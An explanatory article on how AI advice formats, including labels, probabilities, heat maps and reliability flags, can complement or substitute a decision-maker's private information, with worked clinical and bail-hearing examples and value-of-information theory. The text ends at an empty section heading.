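# AI advice formats as complements or substitutes for a decision-maker's private information

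## Decisions, private information and the forms AI advice takes

A clinician has taken a patient's history, examined the patient and looked at a chest X-ray. An AI system has analysed the same X-ray. Its output could be a one-word label such as "abnormal", a probability of disease, a coloured patch over part of the lung, a warning that the system is unreliable on X-rays of this kind, or just the measurements the system took from the image. These are advice formats, which are different ways of passing on what an AI system has computed or detected. Which format helps most depends partly on what the clinician already knows. A judge who has heard a defendant in court and then receives a risk score is in the same position. Economists study such cases with the theory of the value of information, and computer scientists have recently applied that theory to AI advice.

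AI advice often reaches someone who has already formed a view. Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong (2026), in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, interviewed 11 radiologists who use such systems daily and 10 AI experts who work on medical imaging. Several radiologists said they read the film, form a preliminary diagnosis, consult the AI, and then go back to the film to compare. They also worried about tuberculosis, a diagnosis that typically requires the patient's history. A system that has only the film may mislead there, and one participant wanted it to withhold such findings or mark them as uncertain. The patient's history is an example of private information (H), a signal that the human holds and that the AI's advice does not fully contain.

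### What a signal is worth

The *state* is the unknown fact on which the right decision depends, here whether the patient has the disease. The *prior* is the probability of the disease before the evidence in question arrives. A *signal* is anything observed whose distribution depends on the state or on other signals, such as a cough, a blood test or an AI label. After seeing a signal, the decision-maker uses Bayes' rule to revise the prior into the *posterior*. A *payoff* is the numerical score of an action in a given state.

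Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, assign payoffs to a biopsy decision. A biopsy that finds disease scores 1, a biopsy on a healthy patient scores 0, and not doing a biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, which they set at 0.5 for illustration. If the probability of disease is p, a biopsy has an expected payoff of p, so the clinician should order one when p exceeds 0.5.

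Suppose that 30 in every 100 such patients have the disease. With no signal, the best policy is to biopsy no one, for a payoff of 0.5 per patient. Then add an AI label that is right 90% of the time for sick and healthy patients alike. It flags 27 of the 30 sick patients and 7 of the 70 healthy ones. The posterior probability of disease is 27/34, or about 79%, with a flag and 3/66, or under 5%, without one, so the clinician biopsies only the flagged patients. The total payoff is 27 from the 34 biopsied patients and 33 from the other 66, an average of 0.60 per patient.

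The *value of information*, V, is this expected payoff of someone who observes a signal and then decides optimally:

V(S) = E[ max over actions a of E[ payoff(a, state) | S ] ]

So V(none) is 0.50 and V(label) is 0.60. (Some authors use the phrase for the difference between the two.) V is calculated for a reader who knows how often the label is wrong and how its errors relate to everything else the reader has seen. It is an upper limit, and real clinicians may fall well short of it.

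A clinician's decisions are easier to write down as a signal than the evidence in the clinician's head that led to them. In *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2025) treat both human decisions and AI predictions as signals, reasoning that any information people use should eventually show up as variation in their decisions.

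### Each format is a signal

All the formats on the clinician's screen start from the same material, namely what the AI system saw.

| Format | Example on a chest X-ray | How the system produces it |
|---|---|---|
| Label | "Abnormal" | Compares a computed probability with a cutoff |
| Probability | 79% | Computes it from the film |
| Explanation or highlighted feature | Heat map over the upper left lung | Picks out the parts of the film that weighed most in the prediction |
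| Reliability warning | "Low confidence" | Checks whether the film is of a kind on which the system often errs |
| Raw evidence | The film, or measurements from it | Passes it on unchanged |

Commercial systems combine these formats. According to *Methods of Visualizing the Results of an Artificial-Intelligence-Based Computer-Aided Detection System*, a typical tool for chest X-rays marks the location of an abnormality on the image and adds a confidence score. The radiologists whom Sriviboon and Jiamsanguanwong interviewed considered the heat map and the confidence level essential, though one cared mainly about the heat map and only a little about the number. The AI experts proposed other formats, including short written reports and colour-coded warnings on borderline predictions. These preferences do not show which format leads to better decisions.

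The theory requires only that a signal have a joint distribution with the state, and each advice format has its own. Guo, Ustun and Hullman formalize this for explanations, which they define as functions of the AI's inputs and its prediction. This definition covers heat maps, rules, similar past cases and summaries of a network's internal computations. They prove that an ideal reader who already has the inputs and the prediction gains nothing from the explanation. An ideal reader who has all the inputs gains nothing from the prediction either, because they could work out from the inputs everything it conveys about the state.

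No radiologist can extract all the information in a film by eye, so an AI's label may help even someone looking at the same film. An explanation may help by drawing attention to something the reader missed. For an ideal reader, who would extract all the information, the formats differ in value only when the AI saw something the reader did not.

Unlike the other forms of advice, a reliability warning need not point towards disease or health. Guo, Ustun and Hullman note that a statement of a model's accuracy, identical for every patient, can be more useful than a signal that bears directly on the state, if it helps people use their own information better. An ideal reader would already know the model's accuracy and so learn nothing from that statement, but could still learn something from a warning that appears on only some films.

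### Garbling and the Blackwell order

Suppose a faulty connection randomly flips the AI's label one time in ten, independently of the patient's condition and the clinician's findings. The clinician then sees a noisy copy of the label that is right 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 plus 0.1 × 0.1). With the biopsy payoffs, the copy has a value of 0.56, compared with 0.60 for the original. The copy can't be worth more than the original under any payoffs, because anyone who had the original could produce an equally good copy with a random-number generator.

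A *garbling* of a signal is a second signal that one can produce from the first by adding noise, possibly zero, that is unrelated to the state. The noisy copy is a garbling of the label. A label that the system computes by applying a cutoff to a probability is a garbling of that probability, and every format in the table is a garbling of the raw evidence.

One signal ranks above another in the *Blackwell order*, named after the statistician David Blackwell, if it is at least as valuable in every decision problem, whatever the prior and the payoffs. By Blackwell's theorem, this holds exactly when the second signal has the distribution of a garbling of the first. Liang (2022), in *Information and Learning in Economic Theory*, stresses how demanding this condition is. Most pairs of signals have no ranking. For example, one test may never miss a disease but raise many false alarms, while another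 never raises a false alarm but misses many cases. Someone mainly concerned about missing the disease will prefer the first test, and someone mainly concerned about needless biopsies will prefer the second, so neither ranks above the other.

The Blackwell order also assumes a reader with no other evidence, which is an important limit for AI advice. In an example from Liang, the state is a quantity that varies across patients with a variance of 1, and the payoff is minus the squared error of an estimate. One measurement of the state has an error with variance 1, and a second has an error with variance 2. The second has the distribution of a garbling of the first, so the first ranks higher. Suppose the clinician has the better measurement as private information and the AI supplies the worse one. If the AI's measurement is the clinician's own with extra noise added, it contributes nothing, and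 the clinician's expected squared error stays at 0.5. If the two measurements have unrelated errors, the AI's measurement cuts the expected squared error to 0.4. The Blackwell ranking is the same in both cases because it depends only on how each measurement relates to the state. The usefulness of the advice also depends on how the two measurements relate to each other.

*Comparisons of Signals* (Brooks, Frankel and Kamenica, 2024) describes a signal by its correlation with the state and with other signals. Private information can reverse the ranking of two formats. A ranking that holds whatever the human knows requires a stricter relation between the formats than one being a garbling of the other.

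### Standalone value and marginal value

A format F therefore has two values. Its *standalone value*, V(F) − V(none), is what it adds for someone with no other evidence. Its *marginal value*, V(F,H) − V(H), is what it adds for someone who already has H. A developer who tests an AI system by itself learns about the standalone value, but a hospital that buys the system for its clinicians needs to know the marginal value.

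In the biopsy example, the label's standalone value is 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10. Suppose the clinician's own examination is also right 90% of the time, and its errors are unrelated to the label's. If both indicate disease, the posterior is 97% and the clinician orders a biopsy. If they disagree, they cancel out, the posterior returns to 30%, and the clinician does not order one. The payoff with both signals is 0.618, so the label's marginal value is 0.618 − 0.60 = 0.018, less than a fifth of its standalone value.

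When the marginal value exceeds the standalone value, the two signals are *complements* in that decision, and when it falls short they are *substitutes*. Complements require

V(F,H) − V(H) > V(F) − V(none),

and adding V(H) + V(none) to both sides gives

V(F,H) + V(none) > V(F) + V(H).

In the example, the left side is 1.118 and the right side is 1.20, so the label and the examination are substitutes. The second inequality is symmetric in F and H, so if the AI's advice is worth more with the clinician's evidence than without it, the evidence is also worth more with the advice. In *When are signals complements or substitutes?*, Börgers, Hernando-Veciana and Krähmer (2013) reserve the terms "complements" and "substitutes" for pairs of signals that pass the test in every decision problem, which is a much stronger requirement than passing it in one.

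The same sort of evidence can be complementary when a disease is rare. In *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026) consider a disease that affects one person in a thousand. The clinician and the AI each catch 70% of cases and raise a false alarm for 1% of healthy people, and their errors are unrelated. One positive finding puts the probability of disease at 6.5%, and two put it at 83.1%. With the biopsy payoffs above, two positive findings justify a biopsy but one does not, so each signal has a standalone value of zero. The gain per patient from having both is tiny because only about 59 people in 100,000 get two positive findings.

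Amin and colleagues prove that the ratio of marginal to standalone value can take any value from zero upwards. The ratio is close to zero when the AI mostly summarises evidence that an expert already uses, such as an X-ray the expert has read. A second opinion can also add nothing when its errors are unrelated to those of the first. In an exercise set by Liang, two states are equally likely, the payoff is 1 for naming the right one, and each of two independent readings is correct three times in four. The expected payoff is 0.75 with either one reading or both. If the second reading agrees with the first, it doesn't change the decision, and if it disagrees, the two states are again equally likely and the decision-maker can only guess.

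The two values also differ in data from real decisions. Guo, Ustun and Hullman reanalysed an experiment in which people judged, with an AI's help, whether book and beer reviews were positive. For the book reviews, one type of explanation had a standalone value of about half of everything a reader could gain from the text. But nearly all the explanation types added roughly nothing to the information in the decisions people had made without explanations, and seeing explanations barely changed participants' accuracy. The estimate of what they added is rough, because a yes-or-no decision is a crude record of what someone knows, but testing the explanations alone would have made them look much more useful.

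### Complements and team gain

Research on humans and AI mostly uses "complementarity" in a different sense. *Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) uses it to mean that, over a set of cases, the human and the AI together make smaller errors than either does alone. A plainer name for this is *team gain*. Guo and colleagues add a third usage. Their "agent-complementary information value" is the payoff that a signal could add to an agent's existing decisions. This is a marginal value, and it can be positive even when the signals are substitutes.

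Two signals can be substitutes and still produce a team gain. In the first biopsy example, the clinician alone scores 0.60, the AI's label alone scores 0.60, and a clinician who makes the best use of both scores 0.618, although each signal adds far less when the other is available than it does alone. The same pattern holds throughout the main model of Amin and colleagues, in which both parties estimate a quantity from noisy cues. The marginal value of the AI's advice falls as the human's own evidence improves, so the two signals are always substitutes. Yet a human who combines them correctly does better than either party alone, provided each has some evidence that the other lacks. In their simplest case, the expected squared error is 1/2 for the human, 1/2 for the AI and 1/3 for the two together, so the AI's standalone value is 1/2 and its marginal value is only 1/6.

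Measured gains from combining people and AI are mostly disappointing. *AutoAnalysis* (2026), a continuously updated meta-analysis, finds that people with AI assistance outperform people without it by about half a standard deviation across 1,955 comparisons. But in the 171 comparisons that also scored the AI by itself, assisted people did worse than the better of the human or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations. The same research group's 2024 review, *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found a shortfall of 0.23. Results vary widely across studies, so the average is a poor forecast for any particular clinic.

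These figures do not show that human and AI evidence are usually substitutes. An ideal reader who sees the AI's answer can adopt or ignore it, and so never does worse than the better of the unaided human and the AI alone. If assisted people do worse, the likely cause is how they use the advice. Amin and colleagues show that, for squared error and related measures, the improvement over the unaided human equals the marginal value of the advice minus a penalty for using it badly.

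The advice format can also cause an assisted clinician to perform worse than the AI alone. An AI that decides alone acts on all the information it received, while the clinician receives only F. A bare warning may complement the clinician's evidence and still leave the clinician performing worse than the AI, because it omits most of the information the AI had.

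## An example in which private information reverses the ranking of two formats

A warning that omits almost everything the AI detected can still be more useful to a clinician than an accurate label. The following hypothetical example uses round numbers to keep the arithmetic short. It compares a label with a warning about image quality, first for someone with no other evidence and then for a clinician who has already read the image.

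### The decision and the clinician's reading

Half of the patients have a disease. The clinician can treat, not treat, or order a further test. Treating a sick patient or leaving a healthy one untreated has a utility of 1, and the opposite choices have a utility of 0. The further test has a utility of 0.75 whatever the patient's condition. For example, it might always give the right answer but take time and cause discomfort, which together lower the utility by 0.25.

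With no signal, treating and not treating each have an expected payoff of 0.5, while testing has a payoff of 0.75. The best policy is therefore to test everyone, and V(none) is 0.75. The clinician should act on a diagnosis without a further test only if it has more than a 75% chance of being right.

The clinician's private information H is a reading of the patient's scan, either "disease" or "no disease". On clean scans, which make up 60% of the total, the reading is right 95% of the time. The other 40% contain a hidden artefact, a distortion that the clinician does not notice, and on those scans the reading is no better than a coin toss. Artefacts are equally common in sick and healthy patients. Out of 100 patients:

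| | Reading right | Reading wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean scan | 57 | 3 | 60 |
| Hidden artefact | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| All scans | 77 | 23 | 100 |

Because the clinician can't tell which scans have artefacts, every reading has the same 77% chance of being right. That is just high enough to justify acting on the reading, so V(H) is 0.77, barely better than testing everyone.

### The label and the flag

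Format A is a label, "disease" or "no disease", that an AI system computes from the same scan. It is right for 85 patients in 100, namely the 77 whose scans the clinician reads correctly and 8 of the 23 whose scans the clinician misreads. Format B is a flag that marks every scan with an artefact and no others. It carries no information about the disease.

For someone with no reading of their own, the label is better than the flag. Following the label gives a payoff of 0.85, so its standalone value is 0.10. The probability of disease is 50% whether or not the flag appears, so this person still tests everyone, V(B) is 0.75, and the flag's standalone value is zero. The label also ranks above the flag in the Blackwell order.

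The clinician who has read the scan now receives each format, starting with the label. The label and the reading agree for 92 patients, and the agreed diagnosis is right for 77 of them (84%), so the clinician acts on it. The two disagree for the other 8 patients, and the label is right for all 8. The clinician therefore follows the label for all 100 patients, so V(A,H) is 0.85 and the label adds 0.08. The reading adds nothing to the label in this decision.

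A clinician who knows which scans are flagged follows the reading for the 60 patients with unflagged scans, where it is 95% reliable, and makes 57 correct decisions. For the 40 with flagged scans, the reading is worthless, so the clinician orders the further test, which gives 40 × 0.75 = 30. V(B,H) is therefore (57 + 30)/100 = 0.87, and the flag adds 0.10.

The ranking has reversed. The label corrects 8 misreadings, while the flag corrects none but identifies 40 patients who account for 20 of the 23 misreadings. Acting on the readings of those 40 patients would earn 20 points, and testing them earns 30. If the clinician had no better option than guessing, the flag would add nothing.

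A system could also show both the label and the flag. Suppose that the 8 misreadings the label corrects are all on scans with artefacts. The clinician follows the reading on clean scans. On flagged scans, the clinician follows the label where it disagrees with the reading and tests the 32 patients for whom the two agree, because the shared diagnosis is right for only 20 of them. The payoff is 0.89, so the flag adds 0.04 for a clinician who already has the label and the reading.

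### The same accuracy with different errors

The label performs worse than the flag because it repeats most of the clinician's mistakes. It is wrong for 15 of the 23 patients whom the clinician misreads. Suppose the label's accuracy stays at 85% but its errors become unrelated to the clinician's, as they might if the AI analysed a blood sample instead of the scan.

The label and the reading are now both right for 65.45 patients in 100 (0.77 × 0.85) and both wrong for 3.45 (0.23 × 0.15). An agreed diagnosis is right 95% of the time, so the clinician acts on it. For the remaining 31.1 patients they disagree. The label is right in 63% of those cases, which is below the 75% needed, so the clinician orders the test. The payoff is

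V(A,H) = 0.6545 + 0.311 × 0.75 ≈ 0.888.

The label now adds 0.118, more than the flag's 0.10. This is also more than the label's standalone value of 0.10, so in this decision the label has changed from a substitute for the reading to a complement.

| Format | Standalone value | V(F,H) | Marginal value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label that shares the clinician's errors | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Artefact flag | 0 | 0.87 | 0.10 |
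| Label with unrelated errors | 0.10 | 0.888 | 0.118 |

Signals with unrelated errors can still be substitutes, as the label and the clinician's examination were in the biopsy example. Here, however, the clinician can use disagreement between the label and the reading, much like the flag, to decide when the further test is worth doing.

Intermediate cases show where the ranking changes. Let b be the number of patients in 100 whom the clinician reads correctly and the label gets wrong. To remain 85% accurate, the label must correct b + 8 of the clinician's misreadings, so the two disagree for 8 + 2b patients. When b is at most 4, the label is right in at least three-quarters of the disagreements, so the clinician always follows it and the payoff stays at 0.85. When b is above 4, the clinician tests whenever the two disagree, and the payoff is 0.83 + 0.005b, which equals the flag's payoff when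 b is 8. The label becomes more useful as b rises above 4 because, at a fixed accuracy, a label that makes more mistakes on patients the clinician reads correctly must also catch more of the clinician's mistakes.

Accuracy matters, since even a label that shares the clinician's errors would beat the flag if it were more than 87% accurate. But accuracy alone doesn't determine the ranking, even between two labels. A label that is right 86% of the time and shares the clinician's errors gives the clinician a payoff of 0.86, while one that is right only 81% of the time but makes errors unrelated to the clinician's gives 0.873. Amin and colleagues note that higher scores on a fixed benchmark are evidence about standalone value.

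Simulations with continuous measurements show the same pattern. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) studies a cautious rule that combines an expert's noisy signal with an AI's. In simulated investment decisions, the gain over the expert alone was largest when the errors in the two signals were negatively correlated. As the correlation became strongly positive, the rule reverted to the expert's signal. In separate simulations with the correlation fixed at 0.8, combining the signals helped only when the expert's signal was noisier than the AI's.

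Real errors coincide more on some tasks than on others. *Comparing Radiologists’ and Artificial Intelligence Performance Detecting Suspicious Microcalcifications on Screening Mammograms* describes a pilot study with 10 cancer cases and 20 normal ones. The AI did badly on seven cases, and most radiologists answered incorrectly on six. Only one case was in both sets. If the two sets were unrelated, the expected overlap would be about 1.3 cases, so the result fits the unrelated-errors version of the example. With only 30 cases, it would also fit a moderate correlation.

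### A forecast and the forecaster's qualifications

Economists had described the relation between the flag and the reading before anyone applied it to AI advice. In the 2010 version of their paper, Börgers and colleagues give the example of a weather forecast and information about how well qualified the forecaster is. Knowing the forecaster's qualifications helps someone predict tomorrow's weather only if they have also heard the forecast, because they can then judge how much to rely on it.

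Their formal version has two equally likely states and a forecaster who is well qualified with probability φ. The forecast is right with probability ρ if the forecaster is well qualified and ρ̂ if not. Setting φ = 0.6, ρ = 0.95 and ρ̂ = 0.5 reproduces the clinician's reading and the artefact flag exactly. The clinician is the forecaster, well qualified on clean scans and unqualified on the others, and the AI supplies the missing information about which scans are clean.

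A signal that has no value alone can never be a substitute for another, because its marginal value can't be less than zero. Börgers and colleagues point out that this no longer applies to the forecast example if the forecaster's qualifications carry even slight information about the weather. For some decisions, the qualifications are then worth something alone but less, or nothing, to someone who already has the forecast.

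The scan example can be changed in the same way. Suppose that 44% of sick patients and 36% of healthy ones have artefacts on their scans, and that no further test is available. Someone who has only the flag would treat only the flagged patients, for a payoff of 0.54, compared with 0.50 without the flag. The clinician's reading is worth 0.77 alone and 0.79 with the flag. The flag therefore adds 0.04 alone and 0.02 when combined with the reading, so the two are substitutes. If the further test is available at 0.75, the flag adds nothing alone and 0.10 with the reading, as in the original example.

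### Artefacts on real scans

Real artefacts do carry some information about the patient. Krag, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Motion artifacts and image quality in stroke MRI*, studied 775 patients with suspected stroke at a Danish hospital. Two radiology residents checked each brain scan for motion artefacts, and both found them on 57 scans (7.4%). Patients with artefacts were older and more than twice as likely to have weakness or paralysis of a limb. They were also more likely to have had a stroke. The study's counts imply that 40% had an acute ischaemic lesion (damage from a blocked artery), compared with 27% of the other patients. A flag on these scans would be a weak sign of disease as well as a warning about image quality.

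The same can happen in the lungs. *Auto-Detection of Motion Artifacts on CT Pulmonary Angiograms* describes an AI algorithm that physicians trained to find motion artefacts. The paper reports that these artefacts can look like a clot in the arteries of the lung and are especially common in patients who are critically ill or short of breath.

The Danish study also suggests that the constructed case exaggerates how much an artefact harms a human reader. For bleeding in the brain, the accuracy of radiologists' reports fell from almost 100% on scans without motion artefacts to 93% on scans with them, while that of a commercial AI tool fell from 88% to 67%. Only 12 patients had a bleed, so these figures mostly reflect false alarms. Artefacts made no significant difference to how well the reports or the tool detected ischaemic lesions or tumours. On scans like these, a flag would be more useful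 as a reason to discount the AI's label than to doubt the radiologist.

A flag also adds little if the clinician can already see the artefact. Radiologists often can, but Krag and colleagues found that they do not agree well about when one is present. The five residents in the study varied in how often they noted motion artefacts, from 11% to 25% of the scans they graded. Agreement between the two readers of a scan had a kappa of 0.36, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A flag could therefore help somewhat if it is more consistent than the readers.

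*Prostate MRI quality improvement*, a set of recommendations from a working group of radiologists, reports that vendors have begun to build roughly this kind of flag, an image-quality score, into their AI platforms. Nobody has yet shown in clinical use that these scores make radiologists' reports more consistent.

### A risk score and an unreliable record

In the courtroom version of the example, a judge must decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The judge has read the defendant's file. One AI system computes a risk score from that file. Another gives no score but flags one entry in the file, such as a past conviction, as unreliable.

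Many US courts use a score of the first kind. APPR's *About the Public Safety Assessment* explains that the tool applies a fixed points system to nine factors covering age, criminal history, the current charge and past court appearances. It uses these to estimate how likely a defendant is to miss a court date or be arrested again. Judges normally consider these factors anyway, and they typically also know about the defendant's job, housing and family ties, and may hear arguments from both sides.

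The score may still help a judge who weighs the file inconsistently, just as the label corrects some of the clinician's misreadings. But if an entry in the file is false, the score and the judge's own assessment may both be wrong for the same reason, so their agreement offers little reassurance. The note might not help predict whether the defendant will return to court, but the judge can learn from it which part of the file to discount and when to have the record checked before ruling, which is the equivalent of the clinician's further test.

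ABC7 News reported a case of this kind in San Francisco. Staff of a pretrial programme showed a judge, a prosecutor and a defence lawyer the risk scores of a man facing firearms charges. The scores came from a nine-question form. One question asked whether he had served a previous sentence, and he had wrongly answered "no". He was released by mistake five days before a fatal shooting and became one of two murder suspects. Both pleaded not guilty. A note that nobody had verified his answer would have given the court a reason to check it.

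Gaps in official records are also common. Goggins and DeBacco (2024), in *Survey of State Criminal History Information Systems, 2022*, found that US state databases held a final outcome for an average of 73% of arrests. The figure was 98% in Iowa and 17% in Mississippi, where the reasons for the gaps included untrained court clerks and illegible handwriting. States count outcomes differently, so the comparison is approximate. When the outcome is missing, the entry alone does not show whether the arrest led to a conviction, an acquittal or nothing. A note on every incomplete entry would appear so often in Mississippi that it would seldom help a judge tell one file from another.

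Research on judges and risk scores generally concerns the score, not the note. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) review that research in *Man and Machine* and distinguish the recorded facts that both the judge and the tool can use from facts only the judge sees, such as a defendant's expressions of remorse. They stress that a tool that predicts better than judges may still fail to improve judges' decisions when used as advice.

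*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (2024) describes the first randomized field trial, in which a judge received the Public Safety Assessment in a random subset of bail hearings. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, the trial covered 1,891 cases, and the judge's decisions matched the tool's recommendations 70% of the time when the judge had them. Error rates did not differ significantly between hearings with and without the assessment. This result would be expected if the score repeated what the judge already knew, but also if the score was poor, and the tool's recommendations were in fact less accurate than the judge's unaided decisions.

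## Signals that are complements or substitutes in every decision

In the scan example, the label with unrelated errors complements the clinician's reading only because the clinician can order a further test. If the clinician must either treat or not treat, the two signals are substitutes, because the label is worth 0.35 on its own but adds only 0.08 to the clinician's reading. The designer of an AI system often doesn't know which options, costs and disease rates its users will face, so it helps to know which pairs of signals are complements in every decision and which are substitutes in every decision. Börgers and colleagues set out the conditions for each in their 2013 paper.

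### The definition

For them, signals 1 and 2 are complements if two inequalities hold in every decision problem:

V(1,2) − V(2) ≥ V(1) − V(none)

V(1,2) − V(1) ≥ V(2) − V(none)

As in the test for a single decision, both rearrange to

V(1,2) + V(none) ≥ V(1) + V(2),

so either one implies the other. For substitutes, both inequalities point the other way. The definition allows ties because every pair of signals ties in some decisions, for example when one action is best in every state.

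Below, "universal" complements or substitutes are pairs that meet this definition, and the plain words still refer to a single decision.

"Every decision problem" covers any set of actions and any payoffs. It also covers any prior, because the prior affects the value of a signal only by multiplying payoffs:

V(S) = Σ over signals s of [ max over actions a of Σ over states ω of P(ω) × P(s|ω) × payoff(a, ω) ]

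Halving the prior probability of a disease, P(ω), has the same effect on the best action as halving every payoff that applies when the disease is present. A condition that holds for all payoffs therefore holds for all priors. The pair of signals would have the same classification at a hospital with few cases as at one with many, as long as the signals have the same distribution among sick patients at both hospitals, and the same distribution among healthy patients at both.

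*Complementary Information Sources* (Wang 2026) uses "complementary" in a different sense, to describe a menu of sources from which the decision-maker picks one after learning what the decision is. The decision-maker never combines the signals, so the correlation between them does not matter.

### Two coin tosses

Checking every decision problem one at a time is impossible, so Börgers and colleagues build two auxiliary signals from the original pair, each using the toss of a fair coin that is unrelated to the state.

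The first auxiliary signal reveals signal 1 if a fair coin lands heads and signal 2 if it lands tails, and the decision-maker knows which one it is. The expected payoff is therefore ½V(1) + ½V(2).

The second shows everything or nothing. Heads reveals both signals and tails reveals neither, for an expected payoff of ½V(1,2) + ½V(none).

Doubling these two payoffs gives the two sides of the inequality above. The original signals are complements in a decision if the everything-or-nothing signal is worth more than the one-or-the-other signal, and substitutes if it is worth less. In the biopsy example, the one-or-the-other signal is worth 0.60 and the everything-or-nothing signal is worth 0.559, so the label and the examination are substitutes. For the clinician's reading and the artefact flag, the one-or-the-other signal is worth 0.76 and the everything-or-nothing signal is worth 0.81, so the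 reading and the flag are complements.

This construction turns a question about pairs of signals into a comparison of two single signals, which Blackwell's theorem answers. Two signals are universal complements exactly when adding noise to the everything-or-nothing signal can reproduce the one-or-the-other signal, and universal substitutes exactly when the reverse is possible.

Suppose signals 1 and 2 are copies of the same X-ray report. One-or-the-other always delivers the report, while everything-or-nothing delivers it half the time. Anyone with one-or-the-other could imitate everything-or-nothing by tossing a coin to decide whether to discard the report, so the copies are universal substitutes. Now suppose the signals are two halves of a torn page that nobody can read until they are joined. One-or-the-other never delivers anything useful, while everything-or-nothing delivers the whole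 page half the time, so the halves are universal complements.

### Complements and the reversal of meaning

Two real signals are rarely exact duplicates or parts of a message that can only be read together. Börgers and colleagues found directly checkable conditions for signals to be complements or substitutes in every decision in the simplest setting, where there are two states and each signal has two possible values (*realizations*).

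If two signals are each informative alone, they are universal complements exactly when they allow a reversal of meaning. A reversal occurs when a realization of signal 1 and a realization of signal 2 each make a state more likely when seen alone, but together leave its probability at or below the prior. If one signal is uninformative alone, as the original artefact flag is, the pair qualifies even without a reversal.

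Financial economists had already studied news of this kind. *Trading, Communication and the Response of Price to New Information* (Gorton and Dow, 1991) models two traders who learn from each other's trades. In the model, news that looks bad at first can turn out to be good, and the traders may rationally revise their beliefs one way and then the other without any new information entering the market.

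For example, suppose a company is more likely to be profitable if its chief engineer knows the technology it uses. Of 100 companies, 70 have kept both the old engineer and the old technology, and 56 of those are profitable. Ten have changed only the engineer and 10 only the technology, and 2 in each group are profitable. The last 10 have changed both, and 8 of them are profitable. Overall, 68% are profitable. A trader who hears only that a company has a new engineer, or only that it has new technology, lowers the estimate to 50%, because the engineer may not know the technology. A trader who hears both raises the estimate to 80%.

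The medical equivalent is a disease that raises one of two markers more often than both. Suppose that the clinician has measured one marker, the AI system has measured the other, and half of the patients have the disease. For 100 patients with the disease and 100 without:

| | Disease | No disease | Probability of disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both markers raised | 20 | 30 | 40% |
| Only the clinician's raised | 40 | 20 | 67% |
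| Only the AI's raised | 40 | 20 | 67% |
| Neither raised | 0 | 30 | 0% |

Either marker alone is raised in 60 of the sick patients and 50 of the healthy ones, so one raised marker increases the probability of disease from 50% to 54.5%. Two raised markers lower that probability to 40%.

Suppose the payoff is 1 for a correct diagnosis and 0 for a wrong one. With no signal, the clinician is right half the time, for a payoff of 0.50. With one marker, the clinician does best by diagnosing the disease when the marker is raised. This is right for 60 sick patients and 50 healthy ones, for a payoff of 0.55. With both markers, the clinician does best by diagnosing the disease when exactly one is raised. This is right for 80 sick patients and 60 healthy ones, for a payoff of 0.70. The AI's marker therefore adds 0.05 to the payoff when used alone and 0.15 when the clinician already has the other marker.

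This calculation covers only one decision. To cover every decision, suppose someone has the everything-or-nothing signal and wants to forge a single marker. When the coin reveals both markers, the forger reports "raised" if exactly one is raised, and reports "raised" with probability 0.5 if the two agree. When the coin reveals nothing, the forger reports "raised" with probability 0.3.

Among 100 sick patients, the coin reveals the markers for 50. Forty of these have exactly one raised marker and 10 have two, which gives 45 reports of "raised". The other 50 patients give 15 more, for a total of 60. Among 100 healthy patients, the corresponding numbers are 35 and 15, for a total of 50. A real marker is also raised in 60 of the sick patients and 50 of the healthy ones, so the forgery is as informative as a real marker. The forger can also name one of the two markers at random, because both have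 the same error rates. The everything-or-nothing signal is therefore at least as valuable in every decision as a single marker chosen at random, and the two markers are universal complements whatever the costs of treatment and however rare the disease.

In the table, the disease is more likely than its prior probability when the markers disagree and less likely when they agree. Every reversal of meaning between two informative signals must have this pattern. A raised marker on its own favours the disease, but not when the other marker is also raised, so it must favour the disease when the other is not raised. A marker that is not raised counts against the disease on its own, even though this includes the favourable cases where the other marker is raised. Two markers that are not raised must therefore count against the disease strongly enough to outweigh those cases.

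A warning that only weakens a reading does not produce a reversal. In one version of the example, the artefact flag appears on 44% of sick patients' scans and 36% of healthy patients' scans. A reading of "disease" raises the probability of disease from the prior of 50% to 77%. If the scan is also flagged, the probability falls to 55%, which is still above the prior. The flag and the reading are therefore not universal complements, which fits the earlier finding that they become substitutes when no further test is available.

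### Substitutes and uninformative second opinions

The condition for substitutes is stricter. After one signal's strongest realization in favor of either state, the other signal must provide no further information.

Suppose that treatment is worthwhile only if the probability of disease is above 85%, and that neither the clinician's finding nor the AI's can raise it above 80% alone, but together they can raise it to 90%. Neither finding can change the decision alone, so each has a standalone value of zero, but the two together sometimes justify treatment. They are therefore complements in this decision and cannot be universal substitutes. Such decisions are ruled out only if a single realization of one signal can move the belief as far as both signals together ever could. The belief after that realization is an average of the beliefs that the other signal could lead to, so it can be that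 extreme only if the other signal adds nothing.

With two states and two realizations per signal, meeting this condition at both ends is also sufficient. There are two ways to do it.

One signal may supply both extremes, in which case the other never adds anything to it. For example, an ideal reader who has extracted everything from a film gains nothing from a label or heat map that the AI computed from the same film. The later signal can also make the earlier one redundant, as when a clinician who has only the AI's label, "high risk" or "low risk", receives the probability behind it. The label and the probability are universal substitutes, even though a probability can take more than two values. The probability may still be very useful to the clinician, because being a substitute means only that it would have been worth at least as much to someone without the label.

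Alternatively, each signal may supply one extreme, as two tests mentioned earlier do. Suppose half of the patients are sick. Test A, which never raises a false alarm, is positive for half of the sick patients and no healthy ones, so a positive result proves disease. Test B, which never misses the disease, is negative for half of the healthy patients and no sick ones, so a negative result proves health. If the clinician must either treat or not treat, either test raises the payoff from 0.50 to 0.75, and adding the second test doesn't raise it further. If the clinician also has a safe option worth 0.60, either test adds 0.15 on its own and 0.05 when the other is already available. The tests are universal substitutes even though neither ranks above the other in the Blackwell order.

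Two labels computed from one risk score have the same structure if the disease becomes more likely as the score rises. Suppose the hospital's record system already shows an all-clear when the score is below 10%, and the AI adds an alert when it is above 50%. The two never appear together, so seeing either one makes the other uninformative. The alert can still help with patients who have no all-clear, but it would help at least as much without the all-clear system.

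### Why most pairs are neither

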